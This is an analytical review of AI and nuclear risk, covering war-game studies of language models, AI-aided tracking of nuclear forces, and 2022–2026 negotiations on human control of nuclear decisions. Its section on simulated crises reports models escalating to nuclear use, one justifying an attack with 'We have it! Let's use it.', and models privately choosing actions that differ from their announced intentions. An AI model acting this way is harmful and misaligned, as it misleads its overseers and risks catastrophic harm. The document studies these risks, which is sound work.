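Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states could cooperate on using AI to reduce nuclear risk. The United States already uses AI to model the condition of its stockpile and to detect illicit nuclear activity. The AI company Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a tool that identifies potentially harmful conversations about nuclear topics. Of Wan's four pathways, these uses mostly address accidents and unauthorized use. They would do little to help a leader interpret an adversary's actions in a crisis.

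### Language models in simulated crises

As evidence of the danger of AI advice, Su and colleagues refer to "multiple studies and war games" in which language models contributed to escalation, but they cite only one there, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each governed an invented country for 14 turns. On each turn they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and could message one another. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with no incident, an invasion or a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times and told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences.

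Nuclear attacks were rare or absent in four of the five models. When there was no initial incident, they made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions and 0.20 per cent of Llama-2-Chat's. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one in any situation. GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual safety training, chose nuclear attacks about 7 per cent of the time and justified one with "We have it! Let's use it." All five models built up their armed forces even though they could have disarmed, and some escalated suddenly in ways the researchers could not predict. Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

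Tests with newer models have not settled the matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a random "accident" built into the game made its chosen action more severe.

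No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which Payne acknowledges may explain part of the difference.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on single decisions. They used 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but each recommended using them less than 2 per cent of the time.

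Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and part of the gap between their results comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. If the turns were independent, a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each would add up to about 28 per cent over a game. GPT-5.2's 64 per cent is still more than double that. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, in a contest that one side would win.

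Inconsistency is the more troubling result for anyone thinking of using such a model as an adviser. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this difference need not be bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. They had no human answers for comparison, and they caution that a model set up for government work with its own instructions, documents and tools might behave differently.

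### AI and the search for hidden forces

AI could also weaken stability by helping a state's rivals track its hidden nuclear forces, as Borrie pointed out in 2020. A state with a small arsenal may then doubt that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. Su and colleagues expect such a state to respond by building more or different weapons, or by adopting launch on warning. The state might also be more tempted to strike first in a crisis. Launch on warning makes it depend on NC3 warning systems, which can make errors.

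This can happen if a state merely believes that tracking is improving, and the report's evidence is mostly about such beliefs. A 2018 study from Tsinghua University described Chinese and Russian worries about American tracking of mobile launchers. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California argued that the United States might need road-mobile missiles because AI and better sensors could expose its submarines. Su and colleagues also mention a project, reported in December 2023, in which Australia, Britain and the United States would test AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines.

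AI's link to launch on warning is weaker. The United States says China may be moving towards this posture, citing China's new missile silos. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese officer, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. India has reportedly begun keeping some missiles in canisters with their warheads already attached, which would allow a quicker launch. But Su and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet directly connected AI with these states' efforts to build the early-warning systems that launch on warning requires. Missile defences and accurate conventional weapons give these states enough reason to worry even without AI.

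Some analysts doubt that AI will change much. In the title of a 2025 article in the *Countering WMD Journal*, cited by Su and colleagues, R. Sharma asks whether AI will undermine nuclear deterrence and answers, "History tells us that's unlikely". One practical reason to agree, at least for larger arsenals, is that an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at about the same time, because even a few surviving weapons could do terrible damage. Better tracking is a greater threat to a country with few launchers, so the effect of AI may depend more on the size of the target's arsenal than on how advanced the attacker's software is.

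### Conventional strikes on nuclear systems

States can also use AI in conventional or cyber attacks on nuclear forces or the sensors that protect them. The danger is greatest where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, known as entanglement, which Wan's 2019 framework includes as a source of escalation. Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI could add to this risk if it makes attacks on shared systems look more likely to succeed. Raju and Wan find in *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (2024) that crowded orbits, commercial operators and the use of AI in space systems make red lines in space even less clear.

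These weapons are available to countries without nuclear arms, and nuclear doctrines have begun to reflect that. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces allows pre-emptive use against a non-nuclear state working with a nuclear one. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use in response to aggression by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear-armed one.

Su and colleagues give an example from the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, and one strike targeted the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues say the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, and argue that the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive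 to use more AI to speed up its response.

The evidence that AI played a part is thin. On the guidance system, the report cites a blog post from the Center for International Strategic Studies, a Pakistani institute, but no Indian or technical source. The figure of 30 to 45 seconds comes from the adviser, as reported by India's *Economic Times*. As a Pakistani official, the adviser had an interest in making the Indian strike look reckless, though a very short warning is plausible when neighbours fire fast missiles at each other.

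The danger would have been much the same without AI. It came from the missile's speed, the short distance and the choice of a target close to nuclear command sites. Faster software might have helped Pakistan plot the missile's course, but a radar track does not show what kind of warhead the missile is carrying. Keeping conventional strikes away from nuclear command sites would have addressed the danger more directly.

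### Multidomain escalation

Wan's own paper of January 2026, *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, examines how such incidents could combine and how conflicts could escalate towards nuclear use through actions on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace and in the information domain. His main example is Operation Spider Web, in which Ukraine sent 117 drones, reportedly trained with AI, against airfields across Russia in June 2025. The drones disabled an estimated 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers. *Multi-domain escalation risk*, Wan's related chapter in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, uses a wider count of more than 40 strategic bombers damaged.

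Russia still had its land-based missiles and submarines after the attack, so Wan goes too far in writing that it "effectively undermined" Russia's nuclear forces. His better point is about how Moscow might have interpreted the attack. Ukraine seems to have been targeting aircraft that were firing cruise missiles at it, and reportedly did not tell Washington beforehand, but Russian leaders could have concluded that the West had helped or that the purpose was to weaken Russia's nuclear deterrent. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but officials did not.

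Wan thinks misjudgements of this kind are more likely in space and cyberspace because states have little experience there. For example, if one country manoeuvres near another's satellite without notice, the two governments, or ministries within the same government, may disagree about how serious that is. The target of a series of small cyber incidents may regard them together as an attack. Governments that are confident they can control escalation may also take more risks.

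False information can make these risks worse. During the 2025 conflict, mainstream media in both India and Pakistan broadcast AI-generated reports of military successes that had not happened. India's chief of defence staff said the armed forces had spent 15 per cent of their time countering fake news. Wan fears that a more successful campaign could mislead leaders. His examples reveal opportunities for a fatal misreading, but none ended in nuclear use, so they do not establish how likely one is.

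In the *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter, Wan argues that governments have focused too narrowly on AI in NC3, and that the entanglement of conventional and nuclear missions is arguably more worrying. Recent events support him, because weapons have already struck Nur Khan and the Russian bombers, while the dangers of AI in NC3 are still largely a forecast. An agreement limited to AI in nuclear command would not have covered either attack.

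In the January paper, Wan recommends that governments first work out what they mean by strategic stability and which actions would threaten it, then compare their answers with other states, including non-nuclear ones, and map how a crisis might unfold. He also recommends updating existing agreements on military incidents to cover new technology, as Norway and Russia did in 2021 when they extended their agreement on incidents at sea to include deep-sea remotely operated vehicles. He wants regional forums to discuss risks that cross domains and the NPT to have a regular way of reviewing new technology. He also wants companies to take part, since SpaceX has directly affected military operations in Ukraine.

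Because rivals hardly talk to one another, Wan suggests starting detailed discussions among like-minded states, including through war games and joint exercises. He expects these to make deterrence signals clearer and so reduce miscalculation. But in his 2020 paper on NATO, he recognized that Moscow might see larger exercises as preparations for an attack. Allies could agree on what they consider escalatory and still alarm the country they most need to reassure, unless they also explain their conclusions to it.

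Wan called the 2026 NPT review conference, which later failed, a pivotal opportunity to begin this work.

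## Human control over nuclear decisions: proposals and negotiations, 2022 to 2026

Governments that discuss AI in nuclear forces tend to promise that a person, not a machine, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, support the promise but think it is too vague. Before a leader decides anything, AI can affect what a warning system reports, which targets planners choose and which options reach the leader. They made this argument in March 2025, and Su and colleagues developed it in their October report.

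Vocabulary is part of the trouble. A system with a human **in the loop** cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human **on the loop** acts on its own under the supervision of a person who can stop it. **Meaningful human control** has no agreed definition, but the idea is that the person must have enough information, time and power to intervene for the choice to be real. Someone who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation he cannot check is in the loop but has little meaningful control.

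In China, "NC3" refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for planning, decision making and directing forces. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence about NC3 and have different systems in mind.

### Choosing from a machine's list

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Su and colleagues worry that people will come to mistake an algorithm's suggestions for their own judgement.

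Suppose a president hears that missiles are on the way and has eight minutes to respond. Software has ranked three options. It puts an immediate strike on the enemy's remaining launchers first, with an estimate of the lives that would save. It puts waiting for a second sensor to confirm the attack last, because it heavily weights the risk of losing missiles in their silos. The president picks the first option. The government has kept its promise that a human would make the decision, but the president had no time to ask where the estimate came from or which options the software had left out.

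People can also trust a machine too little. Petrov was right to doubt his warning system in 1983, but an officer who always doubted it would be wrong when an attack was real. Many military-AI initiatives therefore call for training. A declaration that the United States opened to other countries in 2023 extends training to people who approve the use of military AI, not only those who operate it.

Decisions that narrow a leader's choices may come long before a crisis. In the United States, military commands nominate and vet targets, and the secretary of defense approves nuclear plans. In India, an executive council advises the political council, which alone can authorize nuclear use. Russia's 2024 doctrine requires someone to judge how serious a conventional threat has become. AI could influence any of these steps, and a promise to keep humans in control of the final order would not cover them.

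In his July 2026 speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball warned that the speed AI makes possible may weaken human oversight of nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. He quoted the commander of US nuclear forces, who had said in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission.

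That remark was about analyzing large data streams and does not show that AI informs launch decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Pentagon is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, though it is also using it in NC3 cybersecurity. This is only partly reassuring, because planning and intelligence help determine what a president believes and which options are available.

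### What governments have promised

In a working paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They also called for procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis.

In March 2025 Su and colleagues described the "human in the loop" principle as narrowly focused on the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a little unfair to the 2022 text, since "informing" a decision could include warning and advice. The text's main weakness is that the three governments did not say which actions are critical or how much a person must do to be involved.

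The United States then had trouble getting other states to adopt the wording. It included the sentence in a February 2023 draft of its declaration on military AI, but dropped it before the launch in November because allies thought the subject needed "much more discussion". Officials from non-nuclear states said privately that endorsing human control might legitimize human decisions to use nuclear weapons. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration without the sentence.

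The wording appeared again in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from the September 2024 summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 60 countries endorsed it, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

China did make a statement with the United States two months later, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement, call it a "valuable first step". It is narrower than the 2022 wording, though. It mentions only the decision and not the actions that inform it, so the president choosing from the software's list would have complied with it.

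Five of the nine nuclear-armed states had thus accepted some version of the principle. In October 2025 Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from the other four:

- **Russia** had reportedly been reluctant to negotiate a joint P5 commitment. The commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He gave the immaturity of the technology as a reason, which leaves room for Russia to change its mind.
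- **India** had largely avoided the subject in official documents, although retired officers and analysts had argued against letting AI launch nuclear weapons.
- **Israel** does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly explain how it would control them.
- **North Korea** had set out conditions for nuclear use in its 2022 law but had not clarified its view of AI.

There is little sign that these four have since filled the gap. In November 2026 Perry World House wrote that governments had fairly easily disavowed algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but had not yet formally committed to renouncing them.

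### Borrowing from the autonomous-weapons debate

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued there that humans should keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets.

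A 2024 UN report on the discussions lists what that might require. Operators would need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. They would also need to be able to limit its targets and where and how long it operates, change its mission, and interrupt or deactivate it. Su and colleagues see this list as worth borrowing from because it is much more specific than "in the loop".

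But governments disagree about the standard for human control even for conventional weapons. The United States largely avoids the word "control". A Pentagon directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The political scientist Michael Horowitz defends this approach, saying that the phrase "in the loop" wrongly suggests that someone guides a weapon continuously from launch to impact. Britain says the right level of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement.

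The standard may also be unsuitable for nuclear weapons. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", so applying its lower conventional standard to nuclear weapons would weaken its policy. The ability to interrupt an attack means little once a ballistic missile has left its silo, because nobody can recall it. The talks on conventional weapons are also meant to keep weapons within the laws of war, but the Red Cross finds it extremely doubtful that any use of nuclear weapons could comply with those laws.

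The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a rule to copy either. In November 2026 states agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to restrain these weapons. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the agreement and left open whether future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

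### Red lines, principles and testing

Su and colleagues do borrow one idea from those talks, a two-tier approach. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control. They would then identify the uses of AI that worry them most and agree on red lines for the extent and type of AI in particular warning, command or delivery systems. National rules would cover related systems such as missile defences and underwater surveillance.

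Writing rules for each function has an advantage over regulating AI by its technical characteristics, because a rule against AI authorizing a launch would apply whichever model a state used. A limit on model size could soon be obsolete, since models are becoming more efficient. Models are also easy to adapt, as Chinese military researchers showed when they turned a publicly available model from the American company Meta into a tool for intelligence analysis.

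The main difficulty is verification, because adding AI doesn't necessarily change how a weapon looks from outside. Even an inspector with access to the software might struggle to tell how much it had influenced a decision, and Su and colleagues think getting the necessary access to nuclear forces is practically impossible.

Governments also have incentives to resist the stricter red lines, and are most likely to accept those that require the least change in their behaviour. Leaders lose little by promising not to let a machine order a launch, because few would want to surrender that power. Limits on AI in early warning could leave them less time to respond to an attack, and a state that thinks it is falling behind may prefer to accept the risk of using it.

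Principles are easier to agree on. Su and colleagues suggest extending the human-control commitment to all nuclear-armed states and adding principles on responsible development, thorough testing and regular review. Outsiders could check whether a government had published such a policy but not whether its armed forces followed it.

Testing standards give states a stronger reason to cooperate, because a government benefits from finding faults in its own systems whatever its rivals do. Su and colleagues propose national standards that include "red teaming", in which testers simulate attacks on a system. In October they also pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for providers of riskier systems. Allies could then develop common methods, as Australia, Britain and the United States already do for some military AI.

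Sharing the results would be harder, because the NPT's non-proliferation obligations limit what nuclear weapon states can tell other countries, and a report of a weakness could show an adversary where to attack. Another suggestion is a shutdown mechanism modelled on what AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It might stop a malfunctioning system, but an enemy who triggered it could disable a country's warning systems or prevent it from retaliating.

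### Limits on weapons and behaviour

The October report recommends an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal. Su and colleagues want the ban to cover platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms, so that states cannot evade it by calling a system conventional. They believe no autonomous nuclear system is yet in operation, so most states would give up little. Russia might object because it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to forbid spending federal money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

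A ban on drones would be easier to monitor than a ban on software, because other states can sometimes see a drone. They would still have to find out whether it carried a nuclear warhead and how autonomously it operated. Extending the ban to dual-capable platforms would close a loophole, but it would also restrict conventional systems that armed forces want, so fewer states may agree.

Su and colleagues doubt that states will accept broad prohibitions and suggest regulating behaviour instead, as the Soviet–American agreements did for incidents at sea in 1972 and dangerous military activities in 1989. New rules could govern how AI-enabled drones and other vehicles behave near nuclear-armed submarines, building on a 2014 naval code that China, France, Russia and the United States have joined.

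Rules for how naval drones move may be the most practical of the proposals. One navy can observe the movements of another's drone without knowing anything about its software, and both want to avoid a collision. The exception is a deeply submerged encounter, which may leave no shared record of what happened. The rules also would not address the risk of a president being given a misleading list of options.

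For signalling, Su and colleagues propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan, and national declarations on how states use AI in their nuclear forces. A hotline doesn't need verification, and either side can test whether the other answers. Declarations might reassure a rival, but they are harder to trust, and a government that wants to keep its adversaries uncertain would have reason to say little.

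### Where to negotiate

Every existing forum has drawbacks. The P5 may fear that rules agreed through the NPT would put them at a disadvantage against the four nuclear-armed states outside it. The treaty on conventional weapons was not designed for nuclear issues. UN bodies include everyone but move slowly, and some non-nuclear states suspect that talks on risk reduction make possessing nuclear weapons seem normal.

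In March 2025 Su and colleagues thought a separate platform for AI and nuclear weapons could eventually be a valuable step. By October they considered a dedicated forum unrealistic, because states had poor relations and differed so much in their use of military AI. They recommended starting with existing forums such as the REAIM summits and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an American initiative in which officials from more than 40 countries talk informally. The initiative includes nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, though its varied membership makes consensus unlikely.

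### Votes and summits in 2025 and 2026

In its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by itself, and to explain how they will carry out those policies.

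The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Both the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear weapon state voted in favour, as RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes.

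That is surprising because the resolution cites with approval the human-control statements of China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. But it asks for more than they had promised. It covers whole command systems, while Biden and Xi had mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it calls for published policies. States that have accepted the principle in their own words may still be unwilling to let the General Assembly define their obligations.

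The United States also changed its position on military AI in general. In 2024 it voted for a resolution on the subject that, according to the United Nations, only North Korea and Russia opposed in committee. In 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar text, which the Assembly adopted by 167 to 5, the United Nations reported. Klare quotes the US delegation's warning that the text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". That warning was about the broader resolution, so it may not explain why Washington opposed the nuclear one.

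Non-nuclear states also raised AI in papers for the 2026 NPT review conference. One group, the Stockholm Initiative, warned that design flaws, biased data or misuse could contribute to the use of nuclear weapons. The conference ended without an outcome document, so it produced no agreed language on AI.

China and the United States made more progress on AI outside the UN. At a summit in Washington on 24 September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi prioritized a hotline for reporting AI incidents and set a November deadline for technical talks. Saalman and Su, two of Wan's co-authors, describe the meeting in SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026). The hotline resembles the October 2025 proposal, but its value in a nuclear crisis would depend on whether military commanders could use it and it covered their systems. Trade officials and company executives played a larger part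 in the summit than in Biden's meetings with Xi, which may steer the talks towards commercial AI.

On 4 December 2026 the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Some non-nuclear states had once feared that such language would legitimize nuclear use, but these countries were now prepared to ask for human control until the weapons are abolished.

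### Too little or too much

Some critics consider human control far too modest an aim. Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, whom Su and colleagues quote, say that commitments without supporting benchmarks and rules offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Su and colleagues largely agree, so they propose standards and red lines. But the states that would have to accept these have been reluctant to go beyond general statements. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian analysis of the General Assembly's resolution, finds that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can achieve.

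Others doubt that wider limits are practical. Russia has argued that it is too early to discuss governance frameworks for military AI because states lack a common understanding of the subject. The technology also changes quickly, governments want to keep their options open while they learn what it can do, and private companies develop much of it.

Perry World House considers these obstacles real but overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could remain relevant for years. Companies' involvement can also help, because negotiators could refer to the testing standards that are already public. These arguments answer the worry about speed well but are less convincing on verification, because a rival cannot tell from a public standard whether a secret warning system has met it.
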